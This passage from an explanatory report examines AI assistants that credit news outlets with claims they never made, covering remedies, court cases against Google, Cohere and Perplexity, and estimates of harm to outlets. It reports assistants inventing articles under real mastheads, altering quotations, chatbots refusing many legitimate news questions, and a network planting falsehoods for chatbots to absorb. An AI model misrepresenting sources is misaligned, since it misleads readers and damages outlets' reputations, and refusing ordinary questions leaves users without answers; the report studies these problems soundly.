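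One correct answer doesn't show that an assistant has stopped making the error. If it makes the error in a fifth of its answers, the chance of getting five correct answers in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An editor would need 14 correct answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, a reader who words the question differently might get the false claim.

### The readers an outlet cannot reach

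When a newspaper makes a mistake in its own article, it can put a correction on the same page and expect some of the same people to see it. It can't do this when an assistant makes the mistake, because the answer appeared in a private chat or on a phone, the newspaper doesn't know who read it, and most of those people never visited its site. If the newspaper publishes a correction, the people who see it are mostly its regular readers, few of whom saw the error.

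Suppose 1,000 people believe a false answer. If 5% of them read the outlet's correction and it convinces half of those, 25 people change their minds. If the AI company sent all 1,000 a notice and 40% read it, an equally convincing correction would change 200 minds. These percentages are invented, but the number of people a correction reaches could easily matter more than its wording. Greene and Murphy's correction had a great advantage because everyone who had read the false stories also saw it.

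An outlet can get a false answer fixed for people who ask later if the AI company cooperates or the assistant finds the outlet's correction. To reach people who have already read the answer, the outlet depends almost entirely on the company.

### What AI companies can do

Notifying users is the only remedy here that helps people who have already read an error. A company that stores its users' chats could search them for the false claim and put a correction at the top of each affected user's next conversation. This would be harder with phone alerts, since a company may keep no central record of summaries generated on users' phones.

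The evidence for such notices is limited but favourable. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people received a correction of a social chatbot's mistake from a web page, an expert chatbot or the chatbot itself. All three corrected the error about equally well, though with roughly 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself than when another source corrected it. Frequent notices might have a different effect.

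Other remedies aim to prevent errors or make them easier to catch. If software copied quotations straight from the article, an assistant could no longer turn Sharon Graham's "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions". This would prevent almost all altered quotations and require nothing of the reader. It would not prevent errors in paraphrases, and an accurate quotation can still mislead if the assistant leaves out the sentence that qualifies it.

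Linking to the exact passage would let readers check a paraphrase in seconds instead of searching a long article. But Pew found that people clicked a link in Google's AI summaries in only 1% of visits, so even if better links tripled that rate, people would click in only 3% of visits. Journalists and auditors would benefit most. Showing the passage beside the claim should help more readers, although no experiment has measured how many errors they would catch.

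A company can also withhold an answer when it can't find support for it. Apple did this crudely when it suspended its news summaries, which stopped the errors. A more selective system would have to accept some mistakes. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 answers misrepresent an outlet, as in the EBU's 2025 study, and a checking program catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the sound answers. The assistant would withhold 96 bad answers and 88 good ones. Of the 816 answers it still gave, 24 (about 3%) would misrepresent an outlet.

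That would be a large improvement, but users would lose almost as many good answers as bad ones. The toolkit lists refusing to answer legitimate news questions as a separate failure. Users would lose less if the assistant withheld only the unsupported sentence and linked to the article in its place.

Most assistants already carry a general disclaimer, which is probably the weakest of these measures. Before they saw the invented stories, some of Greene and Murphy's participants read a poster warning that not all news stories are accurate. The warning had no consistent effect on which stories they believed or remembered, either that day or a week later. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that people disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred specific advice, such as to double-check for accuracy. This is a reason to reword the disclaimers,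 though people may not follow the advice they prefer.

Showing a reliability rating beside each source could make misattribution worse. Ratings should help when an assistant relies on an unreliable source, particularly if readers see them before the claim, since people otherwise seem to give unknown sources the benefit of the doubt. But when an assistant credits an invented claim to the BBC, a high rating for the BBC makes the claim more believable. To help with this kind of error, a company would have to rate both the outlet's reliability and how well the cited page supports the sentence.

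## Establishing who is legally responsible

Opinion polls can show whom people blame for an AI summary's mistakes, but to establish legal responsibility, a court has to decide whose statement it was, whose rights it infringed and what the claimant can prove. No court appears to have made a final ruling on whether an AI company is liable to a news outlet for crediting it with something it never published. The closest decisions come from Germany, where companies have objected to what Google's summaries said about them, and from New York, where publishers are suing over invented articles that carry their names.

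### The Munich injunction

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, and gave advice for victims.

The summary named the publisher, which sells books and magazines from 12 imprints, and one of its subsidiaries. Google's system had apparently confused them with other businesses. According to the official text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), the first source the summary cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning didn't mention either publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with that company.

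On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I issued an interim injunction (case 26 O 869/26) barring Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs.

German law has long treated ordinary search engines as indirect participants in harm done by web pages. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that they become liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable because it regarded the AI Overview as Google's own statement. Google's system had written the summary in its own words, with a structure that none of the sources had. Above all, the summary made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

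The court also thought Google could check such summaries without much difficulty, since it only had to compare them with the pages they were based on. Earlier judgments had protected search engines because nobody could find their way around the internet without them. The court reasoned that people can manage without AI Overviews because the ordinary results are still there.

If Google had been required to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue. The law firm had never made the claims, and Google could have ignored any falsehood that took investigation to expose.

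Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court replied that people who make a false statement remain liable for it even if others could disprove it with further research. German press law already applies this principle to readers who see only a newspaper's front page, so a headline that makes a complete claim is judged on its own, whatever the article inside adds. The AI Overview was also complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

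Pew's browsing data suggest that few readers follow the links. A company whose assistant shows a clear warning beside each answer might be in a slightly better legal position than Google was, but the comparison with headlines would still count against it.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. The court thought it arguable that Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, but it didn't have to decide this, because Google had received the complaint by email and through the form and still hadn't compared the summary with its sources. An outlet that finds a false claim under its name should therefore use the company's own form as well as a lawyer's letter, and keep proof of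 both.

Google told The Decoder that AI Overviews are designed to reflect information on the web and that people can "dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). A few days later, Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it planned to appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). No appeal judgment appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the ruling is still an interim decision by a regional court.

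Google has some basis for describing the errors as narrow. The court relied heavily on the fact that the linked pages did not contain the central claims. Its reasoning is much less useful to someone harmed by a false claim that the linked pages do support.

### What the German rulings mean for a cited outlet

Google's summary made false claims about the two Munich publishers but didn't attribute any reporting to them. The law firm's position was much more like the BBC's in the Shropshire example, because Google cited the firm's article for claims it didn't contain. But the firm wasn't a party to the case, and the court didn't consider whether Google had wronged it.

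The ruling may still protect cited outlets from other people's lawsuits. Suppose an assistant falsely accuses a businessman of fraud and cites the BBC. Under the Munich court's reasoning, he should sue the AI company because the BBC never made the accusation, though readers could blame the BBC anyway.

An outlet could also try to bring a similar claim. A sentence that begins "According to the BBC" makes a factual statement about the BBC, which is false if the BBC reported no such thing. The outlet would have to show that the false attribution damages its business reputation. That would be fairly easy if the assistant had invented a suicide, and much harder if it had only written "experience" in place of "preparation".

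Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability for AI companies. A Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect reputation, to something a chatbot had made up. A court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law, and the Federal Court of Justice can now consider the question on appeal. A Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could in principle be liable for an AI Overview. However, according to PPC Land, the surgeons who sued lost because the court found that the summary wasn't false when read in full.

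A Berlin decision issued four days after the Munich judgment supports the opposite view. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that Google's AI features named its brands when people asked for imitations. Under EU trade mark law, the company had to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication and had control over that use. The court found that the company had shown neither. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own.

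The two courts disagree about what users understand and how much Google controls, partly because one case concerned reputation law and the other trade mark law. The facts also differed, because the pages Google summarised in the perfume case did compare the brands with imitations.

The Berlin court's view of users could both help and hurt a misquoted outlet. If people see an AI summary as a digest of other people's content, they will believe a false claim credited to the BBC came from the BBC, which is the harm the BBC fears. But if naming a brand in a summary doesn't count as using it, EU trade mark law may offer the BBC no remedy.

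### Invented articles under real names

Publishers in the United States have relied more on trade mark law. They argue that an AI company that puts an outlet's name on invented text infringes the outlet's trade mark or makes a *false designation of origin*, a misstatement of who produced or approved something. Both claims come from the Lanham Act, the main federal trade mark statute, and courts apply the same test to them.

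The most detailed ruling so far is in a case that Advance Local, the *Guardian*, Politico and 11 other publishers brought against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. They allege that when someone asks Cohere's Command model for a particular article while web retrieval is switched off, the model often makes up the entire text and presents it under the publisher's name. McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, lists what the publishers have to show:

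1. They own a valid trade mark.
2. Cohere used it in commerce without their consent.
3. That use is likely to confuse consumers about the origin or sponsorship of Cohere's product.

Cohere accepted that the trade marks were valid but disputed the rest.

| Cohere's argument | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Customers pay for access to the model, not for particular answers, so Cohere doesn't use the marks in commerce. | People see the marks in the free trial, which exists to attract paying customers. |
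| The publishers haven't shown that any real user received an invented article. | Examples gathered by the publishers' investigators are enough at this stage. |
| The publishers haven't identified anybody who was confused. | They don't need to yet, because the marks are indistinguishable from the real ones and confusion is plausible. |
| The name only identifies the article that the user requested. | This defence doesn't let a company attribute its own goods to someone else. |
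| Trade mark law shouldn't apply to products that communicate ideas. | The Supreme Court case Cohere relied on doesn't rule out claims like this one. |

Cohere's argument about identification relies on *nominative fair use*, a defence that allows a shop to advertise Chanel handbags if they really are Chanel's. The publishers replied that by Cohere's logic, anyone could put Chanel's name on any handbag. The judge agreed and doubted that the defence applied, but left the final decision for later.

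The Supreme Court case was *Dastar* (2003), about a company that released a video series on the Second World War under its own name without crediting the original producer. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Weaponizing Trademark Law When Copyright Won't Work*, the Court held that "origin" means the producer of the physical goods, not the creator of the content. The judge read *Dastar* as covering only companies that present someone else's work as their own, whereas Cohere allegedly presented its own text as someone else's. Cohere may well return to the definition of "origin", though, because a false byline mainly misleads people about who wrote the words.

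The ruling lets the publishers continue their case but doesn't mean they have won any of it, because at this stage the judge had to assume their allegations were true. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in June 2026, when a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsrooms' policies on using AI, Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports.

A wholly invented article also gives an outlet an unusually strong case. More commonly, the assistant links to a real article but misreports what it says. The outlet's name then identifies the article the assistant used, which strengthens the nominative fair use defence. The reader also knows that ChatGPT wrote the answer and is mistaken only about what the BBC reported. Whether that mistake counts as confusion about the origin of ChatGPT's product remains an open question after the Cohere ruling.

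### The cases against Perplexity and OpenAI

Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the owner of the *New York Post* are suing Perplexity mainly for copying their articles. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) describes an additional claim over made-up text that Perplexity attributed to the plaintiffs' publications. This claim alleges false designation of origin and *dilution*, which is the use of a famous trade mark in a way that makes it less distinctive or damages its reputation.

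A trademark dilution claim doesn't require confusion, so it would suit an outlet whose readers know that a chatbot wrote the answer. But the trademark has to be famous among the general public. *The Wall Street Journal* should pass that test easily, while a small local newspaper probably wouldn't, even though it may have more to lose from one false story.

The courts haven't yet tested this claim. In August 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction or move it to California, which decided only where the case would be heard (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit*, 2025). In April 2026, the court ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user-activity logs, rejecting the company's objection that this would be too burdensome (Moreno, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*, 2026).

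Perplexity has also accused the publishers of repeatedly prompting its chatbot to reproduce paywalled articles in order to manufacture examples of infringement, according to Shopifreaks' *Perplexity accuses Dow Jones of manipulating AI results in lawsuit* (2026). The accusation concerned copyright, but an outlet that collects examples of misattribution should expect the same response. In a suit brought by CNN, Perplexity makes the broader argument that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. That argument seems much less persuasive when someone has asked an ordinary question about the news than when a user has worked hard to get a bad answer.

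Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster's claim against Perplexity is closer to everyday misattribution. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration when AI makes stuff up and gets sued for it* explains that they object to logos, source panels and summaries that imply their endorsement when the content is wrong or came from somewhere else. The *New York Times* is also suing Perplexity, alleging false designation of origin and dilution by tarnishment, which means damage to a famous mark's reputation. Weintraub Tobin's *Trademark Infringement by Hallucination* (2026) calls this "largely untested trademark territory".

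The *Times* also included a dilution claim in its older case against OpenAI and Microsoft, over false text that their models had attributed to the newspaper. But the current dispute in that case is about copyright. Microsoft has asked the court to rule that training AI models on news articles is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The news publishers argued in a brief on 23 October 2026 that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer questions is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that they were still waiting for a ruling in early November.

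A win for OpenAI on fair use would seriously hurt publishers, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for misattributed errors, because permission to copy an article doesn't include permission to credit the newspaper with claims that aren't in the article.

### Proving falsity, confusion and harm

An outlet has to prove that the attribution is false, whether or not the claim itself is true. If the cited article exists, saved copies of the article and the assistant's answer are usually enough. If the article was invented, the outlet would need to search its archive and provide a sworn statement that it never published the piece. In Munich, a sworn statement was enough to establish that the publishers had no connection with the other companies, because Google offered nothing specific against it. Google produced bad customer reviews, but the court held that reviews don't prove their own contents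 and that these didn't support the claims about subscription traps. A full trial would probably require more evidence than this interim hearing did.

Audits show how often false attributions happen, which matters if a company calls an error a rare accident. But a defendant could attack the EBU's study over its raters, its prompts and the age of the models it tested. An audit meant for court should use ordinary questions, keep every answer, including the correct ones, and have outsiders rate them.

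User logs could help answer the objection that only investigators ever see the errors. Suppose experts check a random sample of 400 logged answers that name a newspaper and find false attributions in 20 of them, an estimated rate of 5%, give or take about two percentage points. If the logs contain 200,000 such answers, roughly 6,000 to 14,000 misattributed something to the newspaper. But the logs can't be used to establish what those users believed.

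Cohere argued that an appreciable number of consumers must be likely to be confused. The judge answered only that the cases Cohere cited were decided after the exchange of evidence, so the publishers may need survey figures on confusion later. A researcher could show one group an invented article under the *Guardian*'s name and another group the same article without the name, then ask both who produced it. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second say the *Guardian*, the name raised the share by 25 percentage points.

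The wording of the survey question could decide the result. Almost everyone who reads "according to the *Guardian*" in an AI answer will agree that the *Guardian* reported the claim. The survey should also ask who wrote the answer and whether the *Guardian* approved it, because the legal test concerns the origin and sponsorship of the AI company's product.

What an outlet must prove about harm depends on what it asks the court for. The Munich court granted an injunction without requiring a survey, because it considered an accusation of fraud clearly capable of damaging a publisher's business. An outlet seeking compensation would normally have to show a loss, such as cancelled subscriptions. The BBC's poll on responsibility would be weak evidence of such a loss. Even if an experiment showed a fall in trust, the outlet would have to link that fall to lost income.

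### Rules on attribution

Regulators can set rules that cover every AI answer, without waiting for an outlet to sue over a particular one. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gained the power to impose conduct requirements on Google's search business in October 2025, when it found that Google had a strong and entrenched position in search. In January 2026, it proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and take practical steps to attribute their content properly in AI results.

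How much an attribution rule would help with misattributed errors depends on what counts as proper attribution. A rule that only made outlets' names more prominent could backfire, because so few readers check the cited page. Also requiring that page to contain the claim would address the problem directly. An auditor could test compliance by comparing a random sample of answers with their sources.

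An outlet that opts out by withdrawing its articles should appear in fewer AI summaries, which leaves fewer chances to misquote it. But if the outlet's name was in a model's training data, the model can still attach it to a false claim without access to the outlet's site. The publishers suing Cohere say that its model invented articles when it wasn't retrieving anything from the web.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of content for AI, six months after independent publishers complained to the Commission about AI Overviews. According to PPC Land, these proceedings are about lost traffic and payment for publishers rather than false statements. They could change how much Google owes outlets for using their work and still not require Google to report that work correctly.

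The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap either. The Munich court noted that the Act gives harmed people only an additional right to complain to a market surveillance authority and leaves their claims under national law intact. For now, a misquoted outlet in Germany would have to rely mainly on the same personality rights as the two publishers, and persuade a court that those rights also protect the supposed source of a falsehood.

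## Estimating the effect on outlets and on the supply of news

An editor deciding how much to worry about false answers that cite their outlet needs to know how many readers those answers affect. Nobody has counted these readers, but we can multiply rough guesses together to get a rough estimate and see which guesses affect it most.

### A worked estimate

Suppose assistants give a million answers that cite one newspaper, each to a different reader. If 10% of the answers distort the newspaper's reporting, 40% of the people who read those register its name, 10% of those notice the error and 30% of those blame the newspaper, then

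readers who blame the newspaper = 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 1,200

Far more readers register the name and miss the error:

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 36,000

Some of the 36,000 will doubt the claim anyway, but many will believe it and think the newspaper reported it. Another 54,000 miss the error but don't notice the newspaper's name. They may be just as misinformed, but the newspaper's reputation doesn't affect what they believe.

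All these percentages are invented. Doubling any one of the four doubles the number of readers who blame the newspaper, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Readers who blame the newspaper | Readers who register the name and miss the error | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that distort the reporting | 2% to 15% | 240 to 1,800 | 7,200 to 54,000 | Audits of 2025 and 2026 |
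| Readers who register the name | 10% to 80% | 300 to 2,400 | 9,000 to 72,000 | Guess, informed by studies of news websites |
| Those who notice the error | 1% to 50% | 120 to 6,000 | 39,600 to 20,000 | Guess |
| Those who blame the newspaper | 10% to 60% | 400 to 2,400 | 36,000 throughout | Guess, informed by the BBC's poll |

Auditors have directly measured only the first input. Some published error rates are much higher, but they include errors that don't misstate any outlet's reporting. For example, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers.

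The estimate of how many readers blame the newspaper depends most on the share who notice the error, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Raising that share from 1% to 50% multiplies the number who blame the newspaper by 50 but only halves the number who miss the error. Readers who blame the newspaper would outnumber those who miss the error only if more than 77% of readers noticed it.

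An average also hides big differences between errors. Suppose that 95,000 of the 100,000 distortions are subtle and 2% of readers notice them, while 5,000 are glaring and 60% notice. Among readers who register the outlet's name, 760 notice a subtle error and 1,200 notice a glaring one. Glaring errors are then 5% of the distortions but cause about 61% of the blame, while subtle ones account for 98% of the readers who miss an error. An editor whose main aim is to protect the newspaper's reputation should therefore look for errors like the Mangione headline, while errors like "experience" in place of "preparation" matter more if the main aim is to keep readers well informed.

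Blame also has to change what readers do before it costs the newspaper money. If 5% of the 1,200 stop reading it, the newspaper loses 60 readers. But the estimate leaves out everyone who sees a screenshot or hears about the error on the news. With the Mangione alert, those people presumably far outnumbered the ones who saw the original alert on their phones.

### When worry about fakes helps a newspaper

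The estimate counts only losses, but AI could also help trusted outlets. If people find it harder to tell what is real, they may turn to a newspaper they trust to check for them.

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers and a small share of its website's visitors to take a picture quiz, and 17,199 people took it. The researchers randomly gave them one of two versions. The first showed three pairs of pictures and asked which ones AI had generated, and people got only 28% of the answers right. The second showed similar but real pictures and asked which countries they came from, and people got 88% right.

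People who had tried to spot the AI pictures were more concerned about disinformation afterwards, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also trusted news sources a little less. Trust in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by only about 0.02 points, from 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

Participants in the AI group then read the newspaper more. The researchers could match about 6,000 participants to records of their browsing and subscriptions. Over the first three days, the AI group's daily visits rose by 2.5% relative to the other group's, or about one extra visit per person every nine days. From the sixth day on, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

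The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. In a July 2026 presentation of the same research, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) reported that retention after five months was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI group. Average retention was 96.5%, so the newspaper lost roughly 2.9% of subscribers in the AI group and 4.1% in the other group. The researchers value the improvement at €456,000 a year.

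That is a lot of money to attribute to a three-question quiz, and the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a sample of 6,158 people, 1.2 percentage points is a difference of about 37 subscribers, and the true effect could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.1 points. However, the researchers probably didn't choose these outcomes after seeing the results, because they had said in the experiment's registration that they would track browsing and subscriptions (Campante 2025, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*).

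The benefit also came from the newspaper's existing audience. About 94% of those who took the quiz were subscribers. Visits rose among heavy readers, who averaged more than 11 a day, but didn't change among light readers, who averaged about one every three days. Someone who knows *Süddeutsche Zeitung* mainly from seeing it named in ChatGPT's answers is probably more like the light readers.

A further survey in February 2026, with a different and much smaller sample, found no effect on concern or trust. The sample was still large enough to rule out an effect on concern anywhere near the original 0.3. Perhaps the quiz changes attitudes only temporarily, or perhaps most readers had learned by then how convincing AI pictures can be.

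### Why errors under the outlet's own name are different

Campante and colleagues explain their result with a simple model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet's reporting contains some noise. AI fakes add noise to every outlet's reporting, but a trustworthy outlet can filter some of it out. Its reporting still becomes less reliable, but the outlet becomes more valuable because the alternatives get worse faster.

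Suppose a trusted newspaper has a noise level of 1 and its rival has a level of 2. AI fakes add 2 to the rival's level but only 1 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper's checks stop half of them. The levels are now 2 and 4, so the newspaper's lead has doubled from 1 to 2.

A misattributed error has the opposite effect. Suppose assistants keep crediting the newspaper with false claims it never reported, and readers who notice the errors blame the newspaper. That might add 1 to the newspaper's apparent noise and nothing to the rival's. Both outlets would then have an apparent noise of 2, and the newspaper would have lost its lead.

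The newspaper's fact-checkers can't catch these errors, because they never pass through the newsroom. Assistants may also cite the trusted newspaper more often than its rival, exposing it to more of them. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment therefore gives good evidence that fear of fakes in general can help a trusted outlet, but no reason to expect the same from fakes that carry the outlet's name. A quiz with invented *Süddeutsche Zeitung* headlines could have had the opposite effect.

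Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Fake News!*, came a little closer to this situation by telling people that the news media had got something wrong. A reader who blames the BBC for ChatGPT's mistake believes much the same thing. In a preregistered experiment in December 2024, 637 US adults each read a short story set in an invented town. In some versions, the media had reported falsehoods about a health crisis, either by mistake or on purpose, and in others they had reported it accurately. Separate groups read about traditional media and social media, and a control group read about a harvest festival.

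Participants then said how often they intended to get news from various sources, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (six or seven days a week). These are the averages for the control group and the groups that read about traditional media:

| What the story described | Intention to use TV news and newspapers | Intention to use AI for news |
|---|---|---|
| A harvest festival | 3.18 | 3.11 |
| Media that made honest mistakes | 3.05 | 2.65 |
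| Media that lied | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| Media that reported accurately | 3.50 | 2.57 |

Rasul and colleagues conclude that learning about falsehoods in the news lowers people's intention to use it. Their results only partly support this for traditional media. Both groups that read about falsehoods had significantly lower intentions than the group that read about accurate reporting, but not significantly lower than the control group. Reading about accurate reporting may have raised intentions as much as reading about falsehoods lowered them.

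People who heard that traditional media were unreliable intended to use AI less than the control group did, although the researchers had also expected them to turn to it. The falsehoods can't be the reason, because the group that had read about accurate reporting also intended to use AI less and had the lowest average of all. Political ideology and trust in the media made no clear difference to these results.

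These are intentions, and in the German experiment people's answers were a poor guide to their behavior. Readers said they trusted the newspaper slightly less but visited it more. Rasul and colleagues also asked about whole categories of media, whereas someone annoyed with one newspaper can read another instead.

Other experiments suggest that trust depends on where people think falsehoods come from. *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* reports two experiments in which people read news coverage about misinformation. Most such coverage blames social media, and reading it made people trust news on social media less and print news more. Newspapers seem to benefit when people blame someone else for false news, so an outlet that assistants misquote would want readers to blame the assistant.

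General warnings about AI can also make people doubt true stories. *Echoes of Doubt* reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, some of whom watched videos explaining what generative AI can do. The videos made people more likely to call online news false but no better at telling true stories from false ones. An outlet warning readers about misattributed errors would therefore do better to describe the particular error than to tell them to be suspicious of everything.

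### Fewer visits to the original

The harm discussed so far comes from how readers react to an error. Assistants may also change how much accurate news people see and how much is available.

AI answers affect outlets most directly by keeping people away from the original articles. News sites report sharp falls in traffic as Google answers more questions itself, according to the British magazine Prospect. Reeves mentions a forecast by the AOP, the British publishers' trade body, that publishers' traffic from Google search could halve by the end of 2027. The AOP has an interest in a gloomy forecast, but the low click rates in Pew's browsing data also suggest a decline.

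Readers who don't visit the original article can't notice that it differs from the assistant's answer, and they won't see any correction published there. Less traffic may also make each misattributed error more harmful to an outlet, even if assistants don't make more of them, because one apparent mistake has more influence on what readers think of a newspaper when they have seen little of its own reporting.

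When outlets lose traffic, they also lose advertising and subscription income, which pays for reporting. Licensing deals replace some of that income for some publishers. According to the publishers' association Digital Content Next, OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers and Perplexity's programme includes about 20 outlets. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI is worth an estimated $250 million, or $50 million a year.

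A few dozen deals leave out most of the world's newsrooms, including nearly all local ones. If the money goes mainly to large publishers, assistants could end up with plenty of national news but hardly any reliable reporting on local subjects such as county councils. It is hard to tell how far this has already happened, because local newspapers were losing money long before people could ask chatbots about the news.

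### What replaces an outlet that blocks assistants

A newspaper that gets misquoted and loses visitors may block AI assistants from its site. That is a reasonable choice for the newspaper, but it could make the assistants' answers worse for everyone else.

Suppose an assistant can find 100 articles about a local election, 60 from newspapers and 40 from sites that political groups run. If newspapers block the assistant from half of their articles, 30 remain. The political sites have no reason to block assistants, since they want as many people as possible to read their message, so all 40 of their articles remain. Their share rises from 40% to 57% even though they haven't published anything new.

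This argument is plausible but largely untested. The closest evidence is the Stanford-led audit, in which some models hardly ever cited the BBC and many errors came from relying on other sources. But those sources were not necessarily worse, as the differing estimates of the number of Indian sailors showed.

A good test would compare an assistant's answers to the same questions before and after a major publisher blocked it, with questions on subjects the publisher rarely covers as a control. Auditors would check whether the answers became less accurate, as well as whether the sources changed. The loss of accuracy may be small if the blocked newspaper's reporting is also available through agency copy or other newspapers. It should be largest for local stories that nobody else has covered.

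### False claims that return as sources

Other sources can also repeat an assistant's error and make it look confirmed. For example, a blogger might ask ChatGPT about bird flu and copy the false claim about Shropshire into a post, keeping the words "according to the BBC". If another assistant finds the post and repeats the claim, a careful reader who compares the two assistants will see that they agree, even though both answers come from the same error.

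How much this matters depends on how many new false answers each false answer eventually causes. If that number, k, is below 1, then

total false answers = original false answers × 1 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.1, every 100 false answers become about 111, an increase too small to matter much. If k is 0.5, they become 200, and if k reached 1, the number would keep growing until someone intervened. Nobody appears to have measured k for news. Researchers could start by searching the web every month for the exact wording of false answers found in an audit.

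There is better evidence that assistants pick up deliberately planted false claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that a Moscow-based network called Pravda publishes falsehoods across the web mainly to influence what chatbots say, rather than persuade readers directly. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that what AI systems absorb and repeat is now a greater threat than what they create, partly because state propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media.

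Better web access seems to have made assistants more useful but also more exposed to misinformation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots spread false claims at twice the rate of a year earlier, after AI companies gave them web access and had them answer more questions. Prospect puts the new rate at 35% of responses, and adds that the chatbots had refused 31% of questions a year earlier but now refused none.

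Those refusals explain much of the doubling. If the earlier rate was about 17.5% of all questions, and the chatbots answered only 69% of those questions, then about 25% of their answers contained a falsehood. On that measure the rate rose from 25% to 35%, a clear deterioration but much less than double. NewsGuard's benchmark also concentrates on false claims, so neither figure is the error rate for ordinary news questions.

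Planted claims differ from misattributed errors because the assistant may report the planted page accurately. But the two can combine when a planted page falsely quotes the BBC. An assistant can then cite that page as its source for the quotation, and the BBC has to correct both the page and the answer.

### Partisan sites beside established newspapers

Assistants can also give sites credibility they haven't earned. In September 2026, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on questions about the US midterm elections, involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer described a site it cited as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, one of these sites was the only source named in the text.

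ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). The difference between those two is probably real, but with only 24 answers per chatbot, the differences between chatbots ranked next to each other could easily be chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. This needn't reflect political bias in the chatbots, because the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period.

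NewsGuard built its test around these particular sites, so the 48.2% is not the rate for all election questions. The company also sells a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it profits from concern about the problem.

NPR got a similar result for ChatGPT in a separate test, described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the description "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon*'s stated coverage area is southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. It is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive race. ChatGPT cited at least one of them in about half of NPR's tests.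 NPR couldn't find out who runs them.

AI assistants seem able to avoid citing such sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the network. But Gemini cited partisan sites in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's test, so Google may have filtered out one network and missed others.

If the *Beacon* does describe McCann's plan in detail, it supports ChatGPT's answer, so the answer was not a misattributed error. The problem is that readers don't learn that the *Beacon* exists to promote the candidate.

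Neither NewsGuard nor NPR tested whether a partisan site gains credibility from appearing beside established newspapers. The experiment at Mannheim gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the names of made-up outlets didn't clearly make headlines more believable, but those names appeared alone. A researcher could show people the same answer with the *Beacon* as its only source, with the *Beacon* beside a well-known newspaper, and with a note about who the site promotes. People would then rate how much they trusted both the *Beacon* and the newspaper, because the pairing might raise trust in the *Beacon* and lower trust in the newspaper.

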